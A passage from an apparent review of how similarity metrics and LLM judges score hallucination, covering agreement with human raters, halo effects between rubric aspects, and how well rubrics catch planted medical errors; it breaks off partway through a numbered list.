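Refusals are a clearer case because they do not normally contain hallucinations. Gemma models often refused to answer and got low Knowledge-BERTScores but good scores from the judge and Critic, so the low similarity scores were misleading. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, so their labels measure whether the model answered correctly. This makes little difference to the detector results for Mistral above, since Mistral refused only 72 of the 3,610 questions. It could matter more for Llama, which refused 692 when the prompt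 included examples.

### Faults in the reference text

Even a metric that handled every paraphrase correctly would mark some correct answers wrong. One question in *The Illusion of Progress* asks for one element that a topographic map shows. The reference answer is "Relief", and the model's answer, "Elevation", gets a ROUGE score of 0. Janiak and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognize equivalent wording, but the question has several right answers, including "Rivers", which does not mean the same as "relief".

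A judge that relies on the same reference could make the same mistake. Replacing the formula with a judge therefore addresses problems of wording and meaning, but not faults in the reference, such as the extra information in some of MedHELM's radiology references.

Adding reference texts helps when there are several right answers or several ways to word one. The usual method is to compare the output with each reference and keep the highest score. In the example about drug A, suppose the second reference is "The upper blood-pressure reading fell by 8 mmHg among 240 adults taking drug A." The faithful paraphrase has the same words in a different order, so its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.67 to 1.00, above the 0.92 for the version with the wrong number. But someone had to anticipate that wording, and the wrong version still scores 0.92. An extra reference can never lower an output's highest score,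 so it cannot correct a high score for a wrong answer.

### Short answers and whole systems

The claim that ROUGE suits short answers is strongest when the answers match the reference's format. On NQ-Open, without examples in the prompt, the judge labeled 43.2% of Llama's answers correct and ROUGE labeled 24.2% correct. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the figures were 29.2% and 28.1%. Mistral still tended to write longer answers when given examples, and the gap was 15 points. ROUGE may therefore be good enough for tests whose developers control the answer format and check that models follow it, but not for ordinary conversation.

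Another defence of similarity metrics is that they can rank whole systems correctly even if they misjudge many single outputs, because differences in wording partly cancel out over a large test. Zhao and colleagues argue that the metrics barely distinguish between models, but their data are more mixed. The table gives rank correlations between the metrics and the benchmark's judge for ten general-purpose models, calculated from the paper's published averages.

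| Task | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a cell type | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Answering science questions | −0.21 | 0.03 |

Both metrics ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge for short cell labels, but their rankings for the longer science answers were almost unrelated to the judge's. Ten models is a small sample, and the judge could be wrong too, but the difference between the tasks is large.

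Averaging scores does not remove a difference that affects most of a system's outputs. On NQ-Open without examples, Llama's ROUGE score is three times Mistral's, at 24.2% against 7.8%, while their scores from the judge are only four points apart. The MedMeta scores are also averages, and they still do not separate conclusions based on true evidence from those based on false evidence. Even for cell labels, a reference-based metric can rank systems differently from the judge when one system has had different training. C2S-Pythia, a small model specialized in cell biology, scored 47.3 out of 100 with the judge, compared with 40.8 for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the ten general-purpose models. But on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, C2S-Pythia scored 23.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.6.

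## Do judges agree with human readers?

Much of the evidence against similarity metrics relies on judges' labels, so it is only as reliable as those judges. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, GPT-4o mini agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but it had a reference answer, and most of the questions had one right answer. On longer and more open-ended texts, some judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other, while others hardly agree with them at all.

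### The human ceiling

When experts disagree with each other, as the clinicians in MedHELM often did, no judge can agree perfectly with all of them. The fairest target for a judge is therefore the level of agreement between two experts.

Suppose two experts each correctly label 90% of claims as true or false, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 81% of claims and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A judge that agrees with each of them 82% of the time is as accurate as they are. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time, so agreement between experts is a benchmark for judges but not an upper limit.

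The comparison also has to use the same kind of human rating for judges and people, either one person's or an average. Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their errors, so the average is easier to match than any one person's ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) measured this effect with five judges and three human raters. On a rubric for task quality, the correlation between a judge and one person averaged 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people. The correlation between a judge and the average of all three people was 0.519, and comparing that with 0.474 would have made the judges look better than the people.

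### Checking stated criteria

PRBench, the benchmark of legal and financial questions, has the most favourable result for judges. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three judges grade each answer that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 101 tasks. The graders decided only whether each criterion in the rubric was present in the answer. The benchmark averages nearly 18 criteria per task, so each judge made about 3,500 yes-or-no decisions.

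| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement among the experts was slightly lower on kappa and slightly higher on macro F1, but these differences are too small to rank the models against the experts.

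PRBench's rules make agreement easier because each criterion should be self-contained, test one thing, and be objective enough that most readers would give the same answer. The results also pool every kind of criterion, so they don't show how well the judges handled the ones that penalize false statements.

### Rating research ideas

Judges did much worse at rating scientific hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that language models had generated from the puzzles in their papers. In total, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini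 Deep Research then rated ideas with the same rubric and scale.

No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of these qualities. One problem was that the judges' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the 1-to-9 scale. Explicitly encouraging the judges to give extreme scores increased the ratings' standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether evaluators could tell which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. The Deep Research model was right 41% of the time for feasibility, 43% for novelty and 55% for probability, compared with 50% for random guessing. The feasibility and novelty results are probably below 50% because tied ratings can never match a scientist's preference.

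The judges don't account for all of this disagreement. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, which reflects their taste more than the quality of the ideas. The study also has no direct measure of agreement between scientists to compare the judges against, because each scientist rated ideas based on their own paper. As a substitute, Bao and colleagues looked at peer reviews from 46 conferences and found that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since reviewing a finished paper is quite different from rating a short idea.

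Bao and colleagues used the scientists' ratings to train Qwen3-14B on pairs of ideas. On new pairs, its biology version reached 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. This is a better sign that the judges missed something. The ratings followed a consistent pattern, which the judges did not pick up from the rubric alone.

### Comparing research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model to write better research plans, then recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's. For each of 100 research goals, three experts chose which of the two plans they preferred overall. The experts also checked the plans against each of the goal's ten rubric items, which a language model had extracted from a published paper.

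The table compares three judges with the majority of the experts. The last three columns are for the original model's plans, and the results for the trained model's plans were similar.

| Judge | Same overall preference | Kappa, overall preference | Kappa, rubric items | Share passed, of items people passed | Share failed, of items people failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 22% | 98% |
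| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 49% | 91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 31% | 98% |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 32% | 98% |

GPT-5 had the highest kappa for overall preference, 0.44, with a margin of error of about 0.20. That may be fairly good for this task, because the experts themselves seem to have disagreed a lot. They were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, which was the actual overall rate, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Ties in the experts' scores may explain why the real number was lower.

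The low kappas for rubric items are mostly due to strictness. GPT-5's figures imply that it passed about 18% of the items, while the experts passed about 78%. With pass rates that far apart, kappa could be at most about 0.12, even if the experts passed every item that GPT-5 passed. The actual kappa was 0.10, so GPT-5 agreed with the experts nearly as much as its strictness allowed.

Different standards probably caused much of this. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges were instructed to be stricter and fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justified and no more costly than necessary. The same could easily happen with hallucination. If a judge flags every unsupported adjective and people flag only errors that would mislead a reader, the judge will report a much higher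 hallucination rate even if both would rank the outputs in the same order.

### Does the type of task explain the gap?

PRBench and the study of research ideas suggest that judges are good at checking stated items and bad at rating overall quality. But on the research plans, the best judge agreed with people more on overall preference than any judge did on the rubric items.

The wording of the items seems to matter more. A grader can tell whether an answer meets PRBench's criterion about the timing of payments by reading the answer. One of Goel and colleagues' items requires a proposed system to handle many tools without using significantly more resources, so the grader has to predict whether the design would work. The judges also agreed with each other less on this kind of assessment. Their kappas were about 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan met all the criteria in an item, but below 0.35 on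 whether it was well justified or had overlooked flaws.

So task type and differences in strictness each explain part of the gap. Hallucination scoring includes both easy and hard decisions. Checking "18 mmHg" against a source that gives 8 mmHg is much like checking a PRBench criterion, but deciding whether a conclusion overstates the evidence is closer to assessing a research plan.

### Averages for whole systems

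Agreement looks much better when researchers compare systems' average scores instead of scores for single answers. *FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that answer questions about research on gastrointestinal cancer. Three reviewers scored 12 systems' answers to 24 questions, considering correctness, support from the evidence, citations where the question required them, and whether the conclusions stayed within the limits of the original studies. A judge considered the same qualities and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 5. The correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' average scores for each system was 0.958.

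The next table adds correlations for ROUGE-L and BERTScore, calculated from the paper's published averages. The last column leaves out three systems that the reviewers scored at about 1 or lower.

| Score | Questions used | Correlation with people, 12 systems | Correlation with people, 9 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The reviewers' 24 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Judge | 120 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 1,545 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
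| ROUGE-L | 1,545 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The judge's scores matched the reviewers' best, but its correlation of 0.96 exaggerates its lead. That figure comes from the same 24 questions that the reviewers scored, while the averages for ROUGE-L and BERTScore cover the whole test set. With 120 questions, the judge is only slightly ahead of BERTScore. The three very poor systems also raise all the correlations, because almost any metric separates them from the good ones. The judge still leads without them, but nine systems are too few to show reliably how large the lead is.

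A high correlation can also hide a large error for one system. The reviewers gave Hunyuan-7B an average of 3.48, and the judge gave it 2.25. This 1.23-point gap is bigger than the one between the reviewers' averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3 12B. The reviewers agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 1 on whether an answer contained a core error. Experts in the other studies disagreed far more, so this judge may have had unusually consistent scores to match.

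### Agreement between judges

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often report how well several judges agree with each other instead. This can be misleading because judges can share the same mistakes. For example, three judges can agree perfectly while all missing the same invented citation.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) studied agreement between Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. They scored texts that 32 models wrote for 100 writing tasks at 11 randomness settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. When the judges ranked the models by average score, the rank correlation between judges was 0.99, but on single texts the correlation was only 0.72. Ranking the models was fairly easy because their averages ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10 and averaging removed much of the noise in individual scores. A developer who wants to find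 the hallucinated answers in a batch needs accurate scores for single texts, so the 0.99 correlation is of little use.

Song and colleagues had no human ratings, so neither number measures whether the judges were right. One of their examples suggests how judges can agree for bad reasons. The task was to write an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China, where a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation without mentioning the ban.

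The next procedure, MERG, has four steps. The judge writes down its knowledge of the subject, lists biases that could affect its score, creates a rubric for the task, and scores the text with that rubric. With MERG, Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9. For a technical patent document, Gemini gave 10.0, while GPT-5.1 gave 3.2 and Claude gave 6.4 because they detected invented implementation details. In both cases, the judges disagreed because some of them had found a real error.

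MERG reduced the average correlation between judges from 0.643 to 0.426 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 for texts by Qwen3-235B. By field, the correlation rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing but fell by 0.06 for literature. (The paper's abstract gives the two increases as percentages, but they are differences in correlation.) Song and colleagues argue that knowledge helps the judges apply the professional standards of education and academic writing, while literary quality is more a matter of taste. This is plausible, but the results by field are hard to reconcile with the large overall drop, since the changes for finance and politics were reportedly between those for literature and academic writing.

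Sharing a rubric also raises agreement between judges. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation was about 0.24. When Song and colleagues gave all the judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but let them write their own criteria, it rose to about 0.62. The increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the new correlation, which seems to be the basis for their statement that rubric structure accounts for 62% of total agreement. Sharing the full rubric made little further difference. Judges with different rubrics partly measure different things, so a shared rubric is supposed to produce some of this increase. But the result also means that two judges can agree more without either getting closer to human opinion.

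Mukherjee and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations for their five judges and three human raters.

| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
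| Hallucination | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On hallucination, the judges agreed with each other almost as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Measuring only agreement between judges would have missed this. On a separate set of health questions, where judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people.

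Mukherjee and colleagues describe task quality as objective, because raters could check whether an answer met the task's requirements, and the other two rubrics, including hallucination, as subjective. The correlation between people's hallucination scores was 0.364, which shows that they often disagreed about it too. The study has only one objective rubric, so it can't establish that objectivity made the difference, but the pattern is similar to the one for PRBench and the research plans.

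The "geometry" in the paper's title refers to treating each rater's scores as a direction in space. Two sets of scores with a correlation of 1 are 0° apart, and two with a correlation of 0 are 90° apart. Mukherjee and colleagues used these angles to test whether averaging more judges brings the scores closer to people's. Converted back into correlations, agreement with the average of two people on hallucination was about 0.29 for one judge, 0.41 for the average of five judges, and 0.44 for a third person. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never quite match the third person.

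A panel of judges is therefore worth using if the budget allows, but it can't remove mistakes that all its members share. The choice of members matters too. In Goel and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three judges had a lower kappa for overall preference than GPT-5 alone, probably because Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement was close to chance.

### Predicting each rater's score

A more direct remedy is to collect some human ratings and learn how the judge's answers relate to them. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, did this for conversations in which people used an AI system to find information. The method works as follows:

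1. People write a rubric with several questions. The one in the test had nine, on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality.
2. The judge answers each question about a text, and the program records the probability of every possible answer instead of just the most likely one. For citation quality, the probabilities might be 5% for a score of 1, 15% for 2, 50% for 3 and 30% for 4.
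3. The program combines all these probabilities into one list of numbers. Nine questions with four possible answers each would give 36 numbers.
4. A small neural network takes this list and predicts how a particular person would answer each question, including a summary question about overall satisfaction.
5. During training, the network adjusts its weights to make the real answers of the human raters more probable.

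Some of the network's weights are the same for every rater and others are specific to one person. In simplified form, a layer of the network calculates

$$h_a = \sigma\left((W + W_a)\,x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the list of probabilities, $W$ contains the shared weights, $W_a$ contains the adjustments for rater $a$, and $\sigma$ is a function that lets the network learn nonlinear relationships. The same list can lead to different predictions for a rater who cares a lot about citations and one who mainly wants short answers.

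Hashemi and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error below 0.5 for predictions of overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and real scores. It was half that of the uncalibrated baseline, so the baseline's error was roughly 1 point.

Part of this improvement could come from learning how harsh each person is. Suppose a judge gives three texts 4, 3 and 4, and a person gives them 3, 2 and 3. Subtracting 1 from each of the judge's scores removes the 1-point error, but the judge is no better at telling good texts from bad ones. This correction is still useful, and it might have fixed much of the disagreement over Goel and colleagues' rubric items.

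The network can only use information in the judge's answers, so it can't separate a correct dose from a wrong one if the judge gives both the same probabilities. When Mukherjee and colleagues used a simpler statistical model to predict human scores from all five judges' scores, it left about 80% of the variation on the two subjective rubrics unexplained. Some of that was inconsistency between the human raters, which no method could predict, but the rest suggests that reweighting a judge's scores has limits. LLM-Rubric has more information to use because it takes full probabilities from several questions, but it predicts overall satisfaction, which is a much broader target than hallucination.

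The method needs people to answer the same rubric questions about a sample of texts, and the data must record who gave each rating. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues' health benchmark merges its 15 annotators into one pool, so a network could not learn their individual habits from it. Each person also has to rate enough texts for the network to learn their weights, and developers need to hold back some ratings to test the predictions. They should at least repeat that test if they change the judge or the type of text. Random sampling is inefficient for hallucination. If 5% of outputs contain a hallucination, someone who rates 100 outputs will see only about five that do, so it makes sense to add outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

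## Do separate aspects measure separate things?

A rubric with five aspects is more useful than a single overall score only if the five scores can differ. A judge might score an answer's accuracy too high because its style is good, and then the accuracy score would partly measure style. This is the halo effect, in which one impression of a text affects the scores for every aspect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on the halo effect in human ratings going back to 1920.

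There are two main ways to test whether aspects measure separate things. One is to calculate the correlations between aspect scores over many texts. If accuracy and style scores always rise and fall together, the judge may be scoring the same thing twice. The other is to damage one aspect of a text and see which scores fall. If someone changes a number in a summary, its accuracy score should fall and its grammar score should stay the same.

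### Damaging one aspect

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, used both tests on GPT-3.5's scores for the fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency of news summaries. GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects were mostly more correlated with each other than human raters' scores were. In some cases, its scores for one aspect matched the human scores for a different aspect better than the human scores for the same aspect.

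The team then defined 11 aspects and had GPT-4 alter 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each targeting one aspect. Forty annotators judged a sample to confirm which aspects each alteration should affect. The table shows the average number of points GPT-3.5 deducted, on a scale of 1 to 5, for six of the alterations and five of the aspects.

| Alteration | No contradictions | No unsupported additions | Coherence | Grammar | Simplicity |
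|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts changed to conflict with the source | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| People or things replaced with others | 2.91 | 2.64 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 1.58 |
| A statement negated | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Unsupported details added to sentences | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Unsupported sentence added at the end | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.30 |

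When the facts conflicted with the source, the grammar score fell by 2.78 points, even though the grammar was correct. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that the model had trouble with grammar. Unsupported additions had a much narrower effect, so the halo in this test came mainly from intrinsic hallucinations.

The spelling mistakes are more worrying for anyone measuring hallucination, because they lowered the score for avoiding contradictions by 1.22 points, twice as much as negating a statement did. An accurate summary with typing errors could therefore look less faithful than a polished one that reverses a fact. The comparison is slightly unfair because the misspelled texts had several mistakes and the negated ones had only one change.

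GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both. These models are old, so the effect could be much larger or smaller now. The scores still converged when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges applied a default standard of quality whatever the aspect.

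### YESciEval

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) used damaged texts to test judges of scientific answers. Four open models answered 348 questions from 33 research fields and 73 from biomedicine, based on the abstracts of relevant papers, and then acted as the judges. They scored answers from 1 to 5 on nine rubrics: cohesion, conciseness, readability, coherence, integration of sources, relevancy, correctness, completeness and informativeness.

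Each rubric has a subtle alteration and an extreme one. For correctness, the subtle alteration adds a sentence from another answer in the same field, which is usually an extrinsic hallucination. The extreme alteration adds a sentence from a news report about Olympic basketball.

The judges scored each altered answer only on the rubric that the alteration targeted, so most of the results don't show whether other scores fell too. However, four rubrics share the same extreme alteration, the basketball sentence. The table compares their average scores for 420 test answers to the multidisciplinary questions, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The last two columns are for Llama 3.1 8B after the team trained it as a judge.

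| Rubric | Qwen 2.5 72B, original | Qwen 2.5 72B, altered | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, altered | Trained Llama, original | Trained Llama, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.79 | 2.64 | 4.99 | 4.35 | 4.99 | 1.00 |
| Relevancy | 4.74 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 4.95 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 4.88 | 3.84 | 4.85 | 4.25 | 4.94 | 1.00 |
| Informativeness | 4.68 | 3.73 | 4.97 | 4.77 | 4.97 | 1.00 |

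Qwen's scores fell by about 2 points for coherence and relevancy and about 1 point for correctness and informativeness. This makes sense because a stray sentence about basketball interrupts an answer but leaves the rest of it correct. So at least some judges can tell some aspects apart.

The untrained Llama gave the altered answers an average of 4.96 for relevancy, which is hard to defend. D'Souza and colleagues call this tendency to score bad texts too highly "optimism bias". The subtle alteration lowered Llama's correctness score only from 4.85 to 4.54 and Qwen's from 4.88 to 4.42. But a 4 on the rubric is an accurate answer "with minor exceptions", which seems about right for an answer with one unsupported sentence.

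The team first trained Llama to imitate all four judges' evaluations of unaltered answers. This made the bias worse, raising Llama's correctness score for the extreme alteration from 4.25 to 4.89. They then used reinforcement learning on pairs of evaluations, which trained Llama to favor the better one. An evaluation counted as good if it gave an extreme alteration a score of 1, or a subtle one a score of 3 or less. When the pairs came only from altered answers, Llama scored too harshly and gave almost every unaltered answer a 3. Using pairs from both altered and unaltered answers produced the scores in the last two columns, and an average correctness score of 3.37 after the subtle alteration.

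This removed the optimism but probably strengthened the halo effect. The trained judge gave the basketball answers 1 on all four rubrics, although a 1 for correctness is meant for answers that consistently misrepresent the abstracts. In one of the paper's examples, it scored an answer 1 for completeness because the answer "omits most of the relevant information", but the alteration had removed only the last sentence and added an unrelated one. The same basketball report appeared in both the training and test answers, so Llama may partly have learned to recognize that sentence.

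### Aspect scores that move together

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) calculated the correlations between aspects on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of aspects had a rank correlation above 0.93. Factor analysis, a method of finding a few hidden variables that could account for many correlated scores, suggested that the five aspects were close to a single factor.

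They then measured how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the aspect scores left unexplained. The share was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without, so that model's verdicts must have depended mostly on something outside the rubric, or on chance. A simple halo effect doesn't explain these results, because if one impression determined every score, the aspects would predict the overall verdict well.

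The high correlations could also come from the answers themselves rather than from errors by the judge. An answer based on a misreading of the question will often be wrong, incomplete and irrelevant, and an accurate judge would give it low scores on all three aspects. People show halo effects too, so the fair comparison is between the judge's correlations and those of human raters.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real quality in 12 judges' scores for 977 Portuguese student essays. Across judges, the average correlation between a judge's scores for the five aspects ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the aspect. The study measured halo by how strongly the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores correlated across aspects. This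 correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set of English essays and 0.37 on another. The two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The judges therefore seemed no worse than people, but Sunkavalli considers the question open because an earlier comparison, which used different essays for judges and people, had suggested they were worse. The method would also miss any halo that all the raters share. If every judge overrated fluent essays, the model would count the extra points as real quality.

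So correlations alone are weak evidence that a judge is mixing up the aspects. The altered texts are stronger evidence, because adding a factual error doesn't make the grammar worse.

### Criteria that models write themselves

If a judge confuses the aspects that people define, it might do better with criteria it writes itself. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five models write criteria for four datasets and then score texts with them. The models usually wrote five to seven criteria per dataset, most of which corresponded to criteria that people had written.

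To test whether other models could apply these criteria, the team had several models score the same texts with criteria from Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o. For dialogue, the intraclass correlations between the models' scores were 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. For summaries of biomedical papers, they were between −0.02 and 0.19. The correlation for "accuracy" in these summaries was 0.07 with Llama's version of the criterion and 0.16 with GPT-4o's. Song and colleagues found that sharing a rubric's structure can make judges agree more, but the models agreed little on the biomedical summaries even when they shared the full criteria.

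The models' use of criteria they wrote themselves is probably not the main cause. Even with human-written criteria, their rank correlations with human scores were 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue and −0.09 to 0.30 for the biomedical summaries. The human ratings of those summaries covered readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, so they don't directly measure factual accuracy.

These results also show why a low correlation between two aspects is not enough to establish that they measure separate things, since two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. An accuracy score is useful only if it is distinct from the other scores and different judges can reproduce it.

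### Reducing the halo effect

Scoring each criterion in a separate call is the best-supported way to reduce halo. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 essays. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This method costs more because a rubric with five aspects needs five calls per text.

Feuer and colleagues found that scoring each aspect separately changed the scores greatly but kept the models in the same order. They conclude that scoring all the aspects together had not caused the problems they found. The unchanged order is weak evidence for this, since aspect scores could become more distinct on individual answers without changing how the models rank. Separate scoring is also not a complete solution, because when Hu and colleagues had their judges score one aspect at a time, contradictions still lowered the grammar scores.

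Changes to the prompt have been less effective. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion produced small, unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues also had judges list the relevant errors and their severity before scoring, check their own first evaluation, or read the definitions of the other aspects. Each helped somewhat, but none had a generally significant effect. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, although its aspect scores were most similar when the definitions were short.

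None of these studies measured whether yes/no items reduce halo. These items probably also need separate calls, because GPT-4o answered yes too often when Huynh and colleagues put all the questions in one request. Making a judge stricter doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models label 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but changes in the judges' design rarely affected their accuracy.

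Another option is to require the judge to quote the output for every fault. A program can then check that the quoted words occur in the output, which prevents the judge from penalizing a sentence that isn't there, but it can't check that the judge assigned the fault to the right aspect. The closest method Hu and colleagues tested was listing errors before scoring, and their results give little reason to expect a large effect on halo.

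### How an average hides an error

Even a judge with no halo effect can produce a misleading total. In an invented example, answer A correctly reports the fall in blood pressure as 8 mmHg but is plainly written and leaves out some details. Answer B is well written and complete but wrongly gives the fall as 18 mmHg.

| Aspect | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 5 | 2 |
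| Completeness | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| Relevance | 15% | 4 | 5 |
| Clarity | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| Style | 15% | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The two answers tie even though accuracy has by far the largest weight. With equal weights, the wrong answer would win 4.4 to 3.4. Answer A wins only if accuracy gets more than 40% of the weight, and most rubrics with five aspects give it less.

A simple remedy is to cap an answer's total at its accuracy score. Answer B would then get 2 and answer A would keep its 3.8. But the cap depends on the judge scoring accuracy independently of style. If answer B's good style raised its accuracy score from 2 to 4, its weighted average would be 4.6 and the cap would lower it only to 4, still above answer A's 3.8. It is therefore safer to score accuracy in its own call and report it separately from the total.

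## Do rubrics catch errors their authors did not foresee?

Even a separate accuracy score can't fall if none of its criteria concerns the incorrect fact. Farrow and colleagues give the example of a medical answer that gives a hundred times the safe dose, yet has a rubric score indistinguishable from that of the safe version. Their two experiments suggest this is common. In tests on three medical benchmarks, planting an error in an answer usually left its rubric score unchanged.

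### Correct and hallucinated answers in MedHallu

The first experiment used MedHallu, a dataset in which each medical question has a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Farrow and colleagues kept 490 of 1,000 questions. They dropped the rest because the correct answers referred to a particular study, with phrases such as "our findings". The hallucinated answers rarely did this, so a judge might have told the two apart without knowing which was true.

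Three judges scored the answers with three types of rubric. The generic rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, such as medical accuracy and relevance. OpenRubrics, a model that writes rubrics, produced about eight criteria per question, mostly general ones. RubricHub, a more elaborate method, produced about 29 per question, which specified the facts to look for. The table gives the paired AUROC for all pairs and for the hard pairs, whose hallucinations the most models failed to detect in MedHallu's own tests.

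| Judge | Generic, all | Generic, hard | OpenRubrics, all | OpenRubrics, hard | RubricHub, all | RubricHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.397 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.792 |

RubricHub worked best with every judge, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst judges from 0.21 with the generic rubric to 0.04. With the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B did worse than chance on the hard pairs, scoring the hallucinated answer higher in 47% of them and the correct one higher in 26%. A criterion that states the correct fact supplies some of the information that a weak judge lacks.

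A strong judge gains less from these rubrics. With GPT-4.1, the generic rubric clearly beat OpenRubrics and scored slightly higher than RubricHub on the easy pairs (0.933 against 0.907) and the medium pairs (0.863 against 0.798). RubricHub's overall advantage with this judge came entirely from the hard pairs.

The criteria that check specific facts do most of the work. They made up 79% of RubricHub's criteria for the hard questions. When Farrow and colleagues removed them, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. (The paper also reports that the hallucinated answer never met a criterion that the correct one failed. This is difficult to reconcile with the 19% of hard pairs in which the hallucinated answer scored higher.)

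This was an unusually easy test for RubricHub, because it wrote its criteria with access to the research abstract behind the correct answer. A small model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well. Most rubric authors don't have a text that so nearly contains the answer.

### Planting errors without seeing the rubric

For the second experiment, Farrow and colleagues listed 13 types of medical error that earlier studies had found in models' answers, and revised the list with clinicians. They then planted the errors as follows:

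1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from a medical benchmark.
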